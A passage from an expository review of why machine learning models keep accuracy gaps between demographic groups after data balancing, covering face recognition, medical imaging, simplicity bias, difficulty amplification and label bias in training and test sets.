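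Women still had more false matches after the change. Albiero and colleagues grouped photographs of different people by similarity and found that women's photographs merged into clusters sooner than men's. Pangelinan and colleagues conclude that women's faces are inherently more similar. The evidence does not establish this, because the similarity scores came from the same network. A network trained mostly on men may have learned fewer of the features that distinguish women.

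Other plausible explanations failed. Pangelinan and colleagues selected men and women with matching ratios of face width to height, and the gap stayed the same. Another experiment used photographs of African American men to test whether darker skin causes false matches. If it did, the pairs most at risk of a false match should have contained more dark-skinned men than pairs with typical scores, but the distribution of skin tones was nearly the same in both.

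### What a surviving gap can prove

We can only conclude that a gap that remains after balancing comes from a harder task if the balanced groups are alike in everything else that affects the result and the model has done as well as possible for both.

Researchers can only balance features that someone has recorded. The original X-ray datasets had labels for diseases but not for drains, so other researchers had to add drain labels by hand. Olesen and colleagues found a similar hidden cue for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Among patients without the condition, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images they sampled from the cluster where the model performed worst and 10% of those from the cluster where it performed best. They suspect that the cables help to explain the gap between the sexes for this disease too, but did not test this by balancing the data for cables. Labels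 can also be less accurate for one group than another, which affects both training and measured performance.

Establishing whether a model has done as well as possible is just as hard. Albiero and colleagues took two networks, both trained on gender-balanced data, and tested them on the same photographs of white people. They set the threshold to accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people as a match. The weaker network recognised 90.1% of the genuine pairs for men and 83.7% for women. The stronger one, which had a different dataset and training objective, recognised 99.65% and 99.09%. Most of the weaker network's errors on women were therefore avoidable, and its gap of more than six points was not inherent to the task. But women's error rate was 1.6 times men's with the weaker network and 2.6 times with the stronger one, so the relative gap was larger with the stronger network.

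Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) show in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* that training on a single group is not a way to find the best possible result for that group, even though the model has no other group's data to fit. They trained networks to outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas in abdominal CT scans from two public datasets. Each network trained on only one group: men, women, people under 50 or people over 70. They kept the training sets equal in size and tested each network on its own group and on the opposite one.

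In one dataset, the network trained on men outlined women's left kidneys better than the network trained on women did. Its Dice score was 1.25% higher, and a measure of its largest outline errors was about three quarters lower. In both datasets, training on people over 70 gave better outlines of the left kidney in people under 50 than training on people under 50 did. A task's intrinsic difficulty does not depend on the training data, so something else must have caused the poorer results from own-group training.

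Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more varied. In one dataset, kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres among men and 69 among women. A network trained on a wider range of kidneys may do better on new ones from either sex. The individual results need some caution because the team made 64 comparisons across sex and age, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The team also did not test balanced mixes. But their results weaken the argument from Larrazabal's women-only models. Poor results for women after training on women alone do not show that the models had reached the limit of what the X-rays allowed.

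Cropping the input is another way to separate the model's errors from the difficulty of the task. A crop cannot reduce the noise, because the best possible predictor could already ignore the removed area, so any part of a gap that disappears after cropping must have come from the model. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) cropped heart scans to show little beyond the heart. Results improved for both Black and White people, and the gap between them narrowed. The training set was deliberately unbalanced, with 15 Black people and 4,221 White people, so the experiment does not explain the gaps that remained after balanced training, though the same test would work on balanced data.

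None of these medical studies establishes that a task is intrinsically harder for one group. Stronger evidence would be learning curves from several different models that level off at the same gap between groups, with accurate labels and the likely confounders equalised. The experiment on visible face area comes closest to identifying a cause, because it changed the suspected cause directly.

### A better camera

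Even a real difference in intrinsic difficulty depends on what the model can see. Let *x* be the available inputs, *y* the outcome and *v* a further measurement. The noise then splits into two parts:

E[Var(y | x)] = E[Var(y | x, v)] + E[Var(E[y | x, v] | x)]

The left side is the noise without the new measurement. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain after adding the measurement, and the last term is the noise that the measurement would remove. For the women with the invented disease, the first term is zero and the last is the full 0.10, because the hormone test explains everything that the blood marker cannot.

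The last term is never negative, so an extra measurement cannot make the task intrinsically harder for any group, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the noise is 0.10 for women and 0.05 for men. A measurement that removes 0.06 for women and 0.01 for men closes the gap, while one that removes 0.01 for women and 0.04 for men widens it from 0.05 to 0.08.

Suppose an office's doors open when a camera recognises an employee's face, and the system rejects women more often than men because their hair covers more of their faces. The owner could close the gap without changing how the employees look by installing a camera that reads the pattern of the iris, which hair does not cover. Keeping the old camera and asking everyone to tie back their hair would also close the gap. The difficulty could therefore be attributed to either the camera or the employees.

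Both descriptions are incomplete, because the difficulty came from using that camera on people with that hair, and changing either would have removed it. Women were harder to recognise at the old door but not at the new one. The same applies to chest X-rays. If breast tissue does hide disease in some women, a CT scan could show the lung behind it, though it would use more radiation and cost more.

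Some of the difficulty would remain whatever instrument was used. If an illness depends partly on events after the scan, no model can predict it perfectly from any scan, and one group may be more exposed to those events than another. But researchers cannot tell from a performance gap measured with one instrument how much of the difficulty would remain with a different one. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers work with medical experts to find additional or alternative measurements for the group on which the model performs worse. If a measurement is expensive, they suggest using algorithms to select the patients who would benefit from it.

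## Models that learn the easier group or feature first

Even when the inputs contain enough information to predict equally well for two groups, a model may learn to use that information for only one of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. If the simple patterns work better for one group, the model can perform better on that group even when both groups have the same amount of training data.

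### How a strong signal crowds out a weak one

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which takes a batch of examples at a time and moves the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A salient feature, meaning one that is easy to extract and present in many examples, pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch. The network therefore learns it early, and later examples adjust a network that already relies on it.

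*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varies how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. Deep networks relied on the available features more than the statistically best classifier would, and the paper's theory predicts that a network can favour an available feature over a more predictive one.

Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, helps explain why the weaker feature does not catch up. It makes each example's push on the weights proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. In a two-class task, p starts near 0.5. Once a salient feature has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p is only 0.01, so any other feature in the same example gets about a fiftieth of the push it would have had at the start.

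*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one example, the researchers brightened every training photograph of a dog, darkened every one of a cat, and tested the network on unaltered photographs. The network had learned brightness but not finer features such as whiskers, which were still in the training images.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When both coordinates were needed, it learned to use both. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network did not use the vertical one. Longer training, other architectures and standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network and two partly overlapping features, that strengthening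 the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

Language models show a similar pattern. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a model's error drops as soon as it recognises a familiar phrase or pattern, even if it has not learned the features that involve meaning or reasoning.

Suppose a network has to tell two species of bird apart, using 1,000 photographs from each of two regions. Shape identifies the species in both regions, but colour is easier to learn. Colour indicates the right species in every photograph from region A and in 80% of those from region B. If the network trains on B alone, colour indicates the wrong species in 20% of the photographs, and the network learns to use shape to classify these. If it trains on both regions, colour is wrong in only 10%. The network may then rely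 more on colour and do worse in B than a network trained on B alone, even though both train on the same 1,000 photographs from B.

### Difficulty depends on the model

In this example, region B is harder only for a network that relies on colour. This is model-relative difficulty. Unlike intrinsic difficulty, it can differ between models on the same data.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how much the difficulty of telling two classes apart varies between models. They ranked pairs of broad classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, by how accurately a model separated them. ResNet-18, a standard image network, separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but did much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates.

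They then compared the rankings of ten models. All the rankings were positively correlated, so some of the difficulty came from the images, but some correlations were low. The distance between the average images of two classes, a simple property of the data, explained only about 6% of the variation in the models' rankings. A better measure of the data might explain more, but an audit that counts images and compares averages would miss most of the difficulty.

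### Measuring difficulty amplification

If a network neglects the harder group in favour of the easier one, the gap should be larger when the groups share a network than when each has its own. Bell and Sagun therefore compare two gaps, using the same number of examples from each group:

- *d̃*, the difference in test accuracy when a separate model trains on each group
- *d*, the difference in test accuracy when one model trains on both groups

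The amplification factor is the ratio k = d / d̃. Joint training widened the gap if k is above 1, which is called difficulty amplification, and narrowed it if k is below 1.

Suppose separate models are 90% accurate on group A and 80% on group B, and a joint model is 91% accurate on A and 78% on B. The gap grows from 10 points to 13, so k is 1.3. The same ratio can describe quite different outcomes:

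| Accuracy of separate models (A, B) | Accuracy of joint model (A, B) | k | Result of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 91%, 78% | 1.3 | B does worse |
| 90%, 80% | 95%, 82% | 1.3 | Both do better |
| 90%, 80% | 80%, 75% | 0.5 | Both do worse |
| 90%, 89% | 91%, 88% | 3.0 | The gap grows by only two points |

A higher k is therefore not always more harmful than a lower one. The ratio is also unstable when the original gap is small, so Bell and Sagun estimated k by fitting a line through the results of many tasks.

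### The stitched image task

To control the difficulty of each group, Bell and Sagun combined two unrelated tasks into a single two-class task. The easy group was flowers against aquatic mammals, and the hard group was carnivores against medium-sized mammals. They gave flowers and carnivores one label, and aquatic and medium-sized mammals the other. Each group had the same number of images and the same mix of labels.

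ResNet-18 learned the easy half faster but eventually classified every training image in both halves correctly. On new images, it remained much less accurate on the hard half. The gap peaked after a few steps, then shrank slightly and levelled off above the gap between separately trained models. Most of the increase came from worse results on the hard half. The joint model had twice as much training data as each separate model, but its average accuracy was lower, so an overall shortage of data does not explain the result. Experiments with pictures of clothing and handwritten letters gave similar results, though the final amplification was slight for letters.

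The perfect training accuracy complicates this explanation, because the network eventually fits the hard images too. Once it has fitted the easy images, they contribute little to the gradient, so it learns mostly from the hard ones. It probably fits the remaining hard images with features it already has, or memorises them, and neither works well on new images.

Bell and Sagun repeated the experiment on 30 stitched tasks. They estimated k at 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. Given these margins, the evidence that LeNet narrowed the gap is firmer than the evidence that ResNet-18 widened it. Stitching also complicates the results, because a joint model has to put flowers and carnivores in one class. The regression adjusted for how easily a model could separate such combinations, but may not have removed the whole effect.

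LeNet's low amplification does not make it a fairer choice, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn the task for either group. Across architectures, the more accurate models tended to show more amplification.

Other design choices gave mixed results:

- Widening the layers of ResNet-18 brought k down to almost 1.
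- Stopping training early made amplification worse. The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training, then settled a little above 1.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had almost no effect, although Bell and Sagun had expected it to favour the simpler group.
- A penalty on how sharply the network's output changes with its input brought k below 1 at every setting.

The last result suggests a promising remedy but fits the theory poorly. A low target value for the penalty should push the network towards simpler functions, and a high one towards more complex ones. If a preference for simplicity were the whole cause, low targets should have raised k.

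### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also looked for amplification in photographs of people and homes. FairFace is a collection of face photographs that annotators labelled with perceived race, gender and age. The researchers took equal numbers of images from each race group, matched the groups' age distributions and trained ResNet-18 from scratch to sort faces into nine age brackets.

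The model did worst on faces labelled as Black. Bell and Sagun found that the gap between these faces and each other group was larger after joint training than after separate training, in all but one comparison. The gaps between faces labelled as white and the other groups were all smaller after joint training. Joint training therefore amplified the gaps for some groups and not others, within one model and one balanced dataset. Adding images of faces labelled as Black later narrowed their gap, as did showing the existing ones more often. The age labels were also guesses, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the network or the annotators judged some faces less accurately.

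The other dataset, Dollar Street, contains photographs of everyday objects from homes around the world, along with each household's income. Bell and Sagun sorted the households into four income groups with equal numbers of images, and trained models to recognise 138 kinds of object. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest group and every other group, but slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest group and the two middle ones.

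This evidence is weaker than the FairFace result. The researchers trained only a final layer, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that under-represents many parts of the world. They argue that the pretraining could explain why poorer households had worse results, but not why joint training made the gap larger, since both kinds of training used the same features. There were also too few images to match the mix of objects across income groups. A joint model can learn which objects are common across all four groups, which would make it less accurate for a group whose homes contain a different mix. This could account for part of the increase in the gap.

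### When joint training widens a gap

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for both gaps in a much simpler case, a linear model with an adjustable number of parameters. The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are equal in size and no feature is misleading. In one set of simulations, with three input features for every four examples, joint training generally widened the gap when the model had more parameters than examples and narrowed it when the model had fewer.

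The groups in these simulations needed different rules, so a joint model had to compromise between them. A linear model that has to fit two rules can also produce a k above 1, so such a value does not prove simplicity bias. The theory and experiments also differ in how amplification changed during training. It grew and then levelled off in the larger linear models, but peaked early and declined in ResNet-18.

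Joint training can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave the wrong training label to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The gap between the colours was large when they trained a separate network on each colour, but small when they trained one network on both. The rule for reading a digit is the same in both colours, and the joint network could learn it more reliably from the red examples.

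### Cues that balancing leaves in place

Balancing can also fail to remove a salient feature that is linked to a group. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Researchers can break the spurious correlation between group and label by giving every label equal numbers from each group, but other features in the images may still be spuriously correlated with the label.

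Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using recognition models that identified objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, two collections of photographs of people. They measured leakage, which is how accurately a second model, the attacker, can predict whether an image shows a man or a woman without access to the image. The attacker made one prediction from the image's true labels and another from the recognition model's outputs. It was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%.

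A recognition model makes mistakes, and mistakes blur whatever the labels reveal. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model. They counted any leakage from the model beyond that level as amplification:

| Training set | Images of men and women | Leakage from true labels | After adding errors | Leakage from model | Amplification |
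|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 and 6,601 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 and 3,078 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 and 10,102 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 and 7,342 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but it barely reduced how well gender could be guessed from the imSitu model's outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used unlabelled features. If children often appear in cooking scenes, for example, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the model will predict cooking too often for women, even when the data shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

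They did not test the example about children, but other results fit the idea. When they blacked out every person in the COCO images, the attacker could guess gender from the model's outputs 65.7% of the time, though the outlines of the blacked-out people may have helped. They also trained the recognition network to make gender harder for a second network to predict from its internal features. On the original COCO images, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while F1, a score that counts both missed and false detections, fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. Most of what the outputs revealed about gender was therefore unnecessary for recognising objects.

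The size of the amplification is less certain because the attacker had the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and detailed scores can reveal more about gender even when a model has no bias. Leakage also shows only that a model's outputs differ between men and women, not that the model performs worse for either group.

### Equal noise, unequal errors

Group membership can become a useful cue simply because the other inputs are imprecise. Khani and Liang (2019) proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that adding the same amount of random error to everyone's inputs can produce unequal results across groups, even with unlimited data and correct labels.

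Suppose two equally large groups of students take a test. Their true knowledge averages 40 in group A and 60 in group B, with a variance of 100 within each group. Every score equals the student's knowledge plus a random error with a variance of 100. Across all students, knowledge then has a variance of 200 and error accounts for a third of the variance in scores, so the best linear prediction moves each score a third of the way towards the overall average:

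predicted knowledge = 50 + ⅔ × (score − 50)

The average prediction is 43.3 for group A and 56.7 for group B. The model overestimates A by 3.3 points and underestimates B by 3.3, though the test was equally imprecise for both.

The gap in squared error follows a different formula. Let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from error, Δσ² the difference between the groups' variances in knowledge, Δμ the difference between their averages, and Δp the difference between their shares of the data, each taken as B minus A. The gap is the size of

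λ²Δσ² − Δp(λΔμ)²

Balancing the data makes Δp zero, which removes the second term but not the first. If the variance in knowledge were 50 in group A and 150 in group B, the squared errors would be 61.1 and 72.2, and that gap of 11.1 would remain however large the balanced dataset was.

Giving the model each student's group corrects the averages, but students with the same score then get different predictions. In the original example, the model would predict 10 points more for a student from B than for one from A. The noisier the test, the more the prediction depends on the group. An image network that can recognise a person's group could do something similar without being given the group.

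Khani and Liang found the same pattern in real data. When they added noise to records of 1,994 US communities, split evenly into two groups by race, the gap between the groups' errors in predicting crime rates grew. Noise did not widen the gap between men and women in records of law students, where the two groups had similar averages and variances.

### Subgroups that nobody named

Researchers had to look at clusters of images to find the chest drains that distorted results for pneumothorax. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies this approach to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. A program sorted the test images into 15 clusters based on the model's predictions and on features from a general image-and-text model.

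Accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women, but it ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters. This was partly because the condition's prevalence varied from 8% to 61% between clusters. AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89. In the worst cluster, the model classified almost every image as diseased, detecting 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly identifying only 2% of the normal ones.

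That cluster is partly a product of the method, because the program used the model's predictions to form clusters and so could group images with similar scores. A model will rank cases poorly within such a group. Other clusters are more informative. One with many pacemakers had an accuracy of 76%. Two others had similar recorded characteristics, but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and none of the more than 80 recorded factors explained the difference.

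The training data was not balanced, so the experiment does not measure the disparity that would remain after balancing. But a dataset with equal numbers of men and women could still contain very different numbers of examples from each of these clusters.

### Unequal classes in a balanced dataset

Similar gaps appear between kinds of object, not just between social groups. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined models trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes have roughly equal numbers of images. A ResNet-50 recognised every test image of an ostrich but only 16% of the test images of a screen.

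These are the extremes of 1,000 classes with about 50 test images each, so chance exaggerates the difference. Averages over many classes are more reliable. Cui and colleagues sorted the classes into thirds by ResNet-50's accuracy. A vision transformer, which is a different type of network, scored 95.4% on the easiest third and 68.9% on the hardest.

Some of the gap came from the labels. ImageNet allows one label per image, but a photograph of a screen often includes a keyboard. When Cui and colleagues used a version of the test set that accepts several correct labels, accuracy on the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. The harder classes also contained more varied images, so the same number of examples included fewer of each kind of scene.

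The models mistook images of other classes for the hard classes, rather than predicting the hard classes too rarely, as they do with rare classes. Cui and colleagues show that, once training has converged, the probabilities that a network assigns to a class across all training images add up to the number of images in that class. If a class has 1,000 images and the probabilities assigned to it for images of other classes add up to 300, those for its own images add up to 700, an average of 0.70 each. This relationship links confusion to low accuracy, but it does not show which came first.

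Altering and mixing the training images raised the vision transformer's accuracy by 4.7 points on the hardest third of classes and 1.4 points on the easiest third. But the error rate fell proportionally less on the hardest third, by 13% compared with 23% on the easiest.

Cui and colleagues did not compare joint and separate training, so their results show that balanced data can leave large gaps but not that joint training widened them.

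### Larger pretrained models

On Dollar Street, most of the evidence suggests that larger models pretrained on more varied data improve results for poorer households without closing the gap with richer ones. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models of three sizes, pretrained on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. The smallest model with the smallest collection recognised 29.4% of the objects in the poorest homes and 62.0% in the richest. The largest model with the largest collection recognised 34.1% and 66.1%. Across all nine combinations of model and collection size, the gap stayed between 29 and 33 points.

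Other comparisons found that the gap grew as models improved. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), models that scored better on standard tests had a larger gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street. *DataComp* (2023) reports that more accurate models had a larger gap between the worst-served group and the rest.

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) provides the main evidence in the other direction. Its large networks, pretrained without labels on random internet images, outperformed conventionally trained ones by 23% for low-income households and 21% for the African region, with the smallest gains for rich households and for America and Europe. These are relative gains, so the same rise in percentage points looks larger when the starting accuracy is low. For example, a nine-point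 rise is a gain of about 23% from a starting accuracy of 40%, but 11% from 80%.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. GeoDE, another collection of household objects from around the world, shows much smaller gaps between regions. *DataComp* found that performance on every GeoDE region improved steadily with scale, whereas *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* found that larger models and datasets did not narrow the gap between Europe and Africa.

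None of these comparisons used balanced pretraining data or measured k, so a persistent gap could come from too few images of poorer homes, from harder images or from the way the models learn. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pretrain a separate large model on each income group and another on all the groups together. Dollar Street has fewer than 24,000 images, which is far too few for that.

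## Wrong labels in training and in testing

Researchers measure performance gaps between groups by comparing a model's predictions with recorded labels, some of which are wrong. Wrong labels in the training data can make the model perform worse for one group, and those in the test data can show a false gap or hide a real one. Including the same number of examples from each group doesn't correct either problem.

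The effect of wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Label noise is random error, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box. Label bias is systematic error, in one direction or for one kind of case. Petersen and colleagues give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that doctors underdiagnose and that is thought to affect mainly women. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) defines label bias more broadly, as any difference in error rates between groups, even if the errors within each group are random.

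### What each kind of error teaches a model

Let *p* be the true probability that a patient with certain inputs is ill. If random errors flip a fraction *e* of the labels, the share of such patients recorded as ill is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as *e* is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when *p* is. A model that calls patients ill when illness is more likely than not can therefore still learn the right rule. But it needs more data, because the errors multiply the contrast between ill and healthy patients by 1 − 2*e*. When *e* is 12%, this factor is 0.76, and the model needs about 1.7 times as many examples (1/0.76²) to classify borderline patients equally reliably. For this reason alone, a model can do worse on a group with noisier labels even when each group has the same number of examples.

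Suppose instead that doctors miss a fraction *f* of the ill patients in one group and never record a healthy patient as ill. The share recorded as ill is then (1 − f)p, which is above one half only when *p* is above 0.5/(1 − f). If *f* is 20%, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the model classifies everyone whose *p* is between the two as healthy, even if it is trained on more data with the same errors.

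Biased labels also distort predicted risks. Suppose doctors miss 20% of ill women and no ill men, and a model gives a man and a woman each a 40% risk, which is correct according to the records. The man's true risk is 40%, but the woman's is 50%, because the records identify only four fifths of the ill women as ill. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group according to biased labels, it corresponds to different risks according to the true labels, except in special cases where the errors cancel out.

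### Biased labels compared with missing data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the harm from biased labels with the harm from under-representation. In seven datasets, they either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data alone and measured the gap in sensitivity. Five of their eight comparisons show the range of results:

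| Task and groups | Original data | Group removed entirely | 20% of its positives changed | All its positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
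| Employment, white and other people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Changing all the group's positive labels widened the gap significantly in six of the eight comparisons, while removing the group from the training data did so in two. For chest X-rays, mislabelling a fifth of women's positive cases did slightly more harm than training on no women.

The last two rows differ because the other inputs in those datasets reveal little about a person's group. A classifier predicting the group from them had an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.998 for predicting sex from the chest X-rays. A model can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group only if it can tell the groups apart. Otherwise it must use one rule for both, so the errors spread to everyone and the gap stays small. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same pattern in medical images with simulated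 underdiagnosis. When the groups were hard to distinguish, performance on the underdiagnosed group mostly recovered, because the model learned the right rule from the correctly labelled group.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a group out can be better than including it with bad labels. When 20% of the positive labels were changed, the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs. The test labels were the original ones, which may also have been biased.

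### Apparent gaps and hidden gaps

Label errors in a test set change the score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a two-class task is *a*, and random errors, independent of the model's own, flip a fraction *e* of the test labels. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

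If a model's true accuracy is 90% in both groups, but 2% of the test labels are wrong in group A and 12% in group B, its measured accuracy is 88.4% in group A and 80.4% in group B. The wrong labels account for the entire 8-point gap.

Label noise can also hide a real gap in accuracy. If the true accuracy is 86% in group A and 95% in group B, the same unequal label error rates give measured accuracies of 84.6% and 84.2%. Such differences are realistic. Petersen and colleagues cite an audit of standard chest X-ray datasets that found the most label noise in the oldest patients.

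The formula no longer applies when the model has learned the same errors that are in the test labels. Suppose 100 women in a test set are ill, but doctors recorded only 80 of them as ill. If the model was trained on similar records and detects exactly those 80, its measured sensitivity is 100% but its true sensitivity is 80%, and comparing its predictions with the recorded labels cannot reveal the difference.

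### Tumour outlines in breast MRI

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used two sets of labels for the same images to measure how the worse set affected the gap between age groups. The images came from MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. Each scan has one tumour outline from expert radiologists and another from a neural network trained on other data. The automatic outlines matched the expert ones less well in younger patients, though age explained only about 1% of the variation.

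The researchers trained a network on expert outlines from equal numbers of patients in three age groups, with 349 in each. They then scored the same predictions against both sets of outlines. In further experiments, they changed the training data and scored the results against the expert outlines. The scores below are average Dice scores, which measure overlap, and the gap is between the youngest and oldest groups:

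| Training data | Scored against | 40 and under | 40 to 55 | 55 and over | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| Expert outlines | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Some automatic outlines for the youngest | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Some automatic outlines for the oldest | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 | 0.015 |
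| Expert outlines, balanced by difficulty | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Automatic outlines | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 | 0.0006 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most reliable, because both use the same predictions. Scoring those predictions against the automatic outlines made the gap 40% larger. An auditor with only those labels would have attributed the whole gap to the model, even though part of it came from the labels.

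Training on the automatic outlines also lowered the score most for the youngest patients, by 0.051 compared with 0.025 for the oldest, and the gap widened by 66%. The training set was balanced by age in both cases, so the difference came from the labels or from chance variation between training runs.

Parikh and colleagues tested whether the gap depended on label quality in one age group by replacing expert outlines with automatic ones, first for the youngest patients and then for the oldest. They concluded that the swap had no meaningful effect. But they swapped only the cases where two experts had rated the automatic outline as good and it closely matched the expert one, so the test shows little about the effect of worse labels. The gap also rose to 0.057 after the swap for the oldest patients, mainly because their results improved. If a change of that size is not meaningful, the rise to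 0.066 after training on automatic outlines is less notable too.

In the next experiment, every age group had 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones, and the gap was still 0.036. Parikh and colleagues concluded from this that younger patients' cases are intrinsically harder to learn. They suggested that the hard cases differ qualitatively between age groups, since the youngest patients' tumours were on average 66% larger than the oldest patients' and varied more in size.

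This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The difficulty grades were based on the quality of the automatic outlines, judged by two experts' ratings and the match with the expert outlines, so they measured difficulty for one particular network. There were also only two grades, so the youngest patients' hard cases could still have been harder than everyone else's. As with the men's Alzheimer's scans, more examples might also overcome the greater variety. Larger tumours should, if anything, have raised the youngest patients' scores, because a boundary error of a given width takes up a smaller part of a large tumour.

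The gap of 0.040 is also small compared with the spread of scores within each age group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. From the published figures, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.07, so the fall to 0.036 is too small to interpret. The youngest and middle groups scored almost the same, which suggests that the oldest patients were easier rather than that the youngest were unusually hard. The expert outlines may also be less accurate in younger women, since dense breast tissue can obscure the edge of a tumour for radiologists as well as for networks. The gap persisted after balancing by age and by a coarse measure of difficulty, but the experiment does not establish why.

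### Test labels that share the model's errors

Automatic labels do not always exaggerate a gap. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a network that outlines the bones and discs of the neck in MRI scans. They scored its predictions for 76 scans against expert outlines and against those of a second network, which had been trained on many of the same expert labels. The average Dice score was higher against the second network (0.973) than against the experts (0.897) because the two networks made similar mistakes.

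The difference between the best and worst age groups' median scores was 2.7 points with the expert labels and 0.6 with the automatic ones. Only the smaller difference was statistically significant, because scores within each group varied a quarter as much with the automatic labels. An audit that reported only p-values would therefore have missed the larger difference. Of 63 tests for group differences, none was significant with the expert labels and 11 were with the automatic ones, all of them for age.

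In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors themselves. They used face photographs with outlines of the face, left the men's outlines alone and shrank a growing share of the women's, in both the training and the test labels. They measured the gap in overlap between predicted and recorded outlines:

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered labels | Gap measured with the correct labels |
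|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The measured gap fell slightly while the true gap tripled, probably because the network learned to match the majority of its training labels. While at least half of the women's outlines in training were correct, the network drew mostly correct outlines, which scored worse against the altered test labels. Once most of the training outlines were too small, it drew small outlines too, and these matched the test labels even though they did not fit the faces.

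Standard remedies did not help in the face experiment. With half of the women's outlines altered, methods designed for noisy labels and methods that push a model towards equal results across groups left a true gap of 5.5 to 6.7 points. A new method that made the network draw every face in the style of the men's outlines reduced the gap to 0.5 points, but this required knowing that the men's labels were the correct ones.

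Parikh and colleagues also looked for the errors without using correct labels. They trained networks on part of the data and counted the places where confident predictions for the rest contradicted the recorded labels. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no outlines altered to 15.0% with half of the women's outlines altered, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were altered, because the networks had learned the errors. Harder images can also cause disagreement, so an expert still has to check the labels that the method flags.

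### Translated mathematics problems

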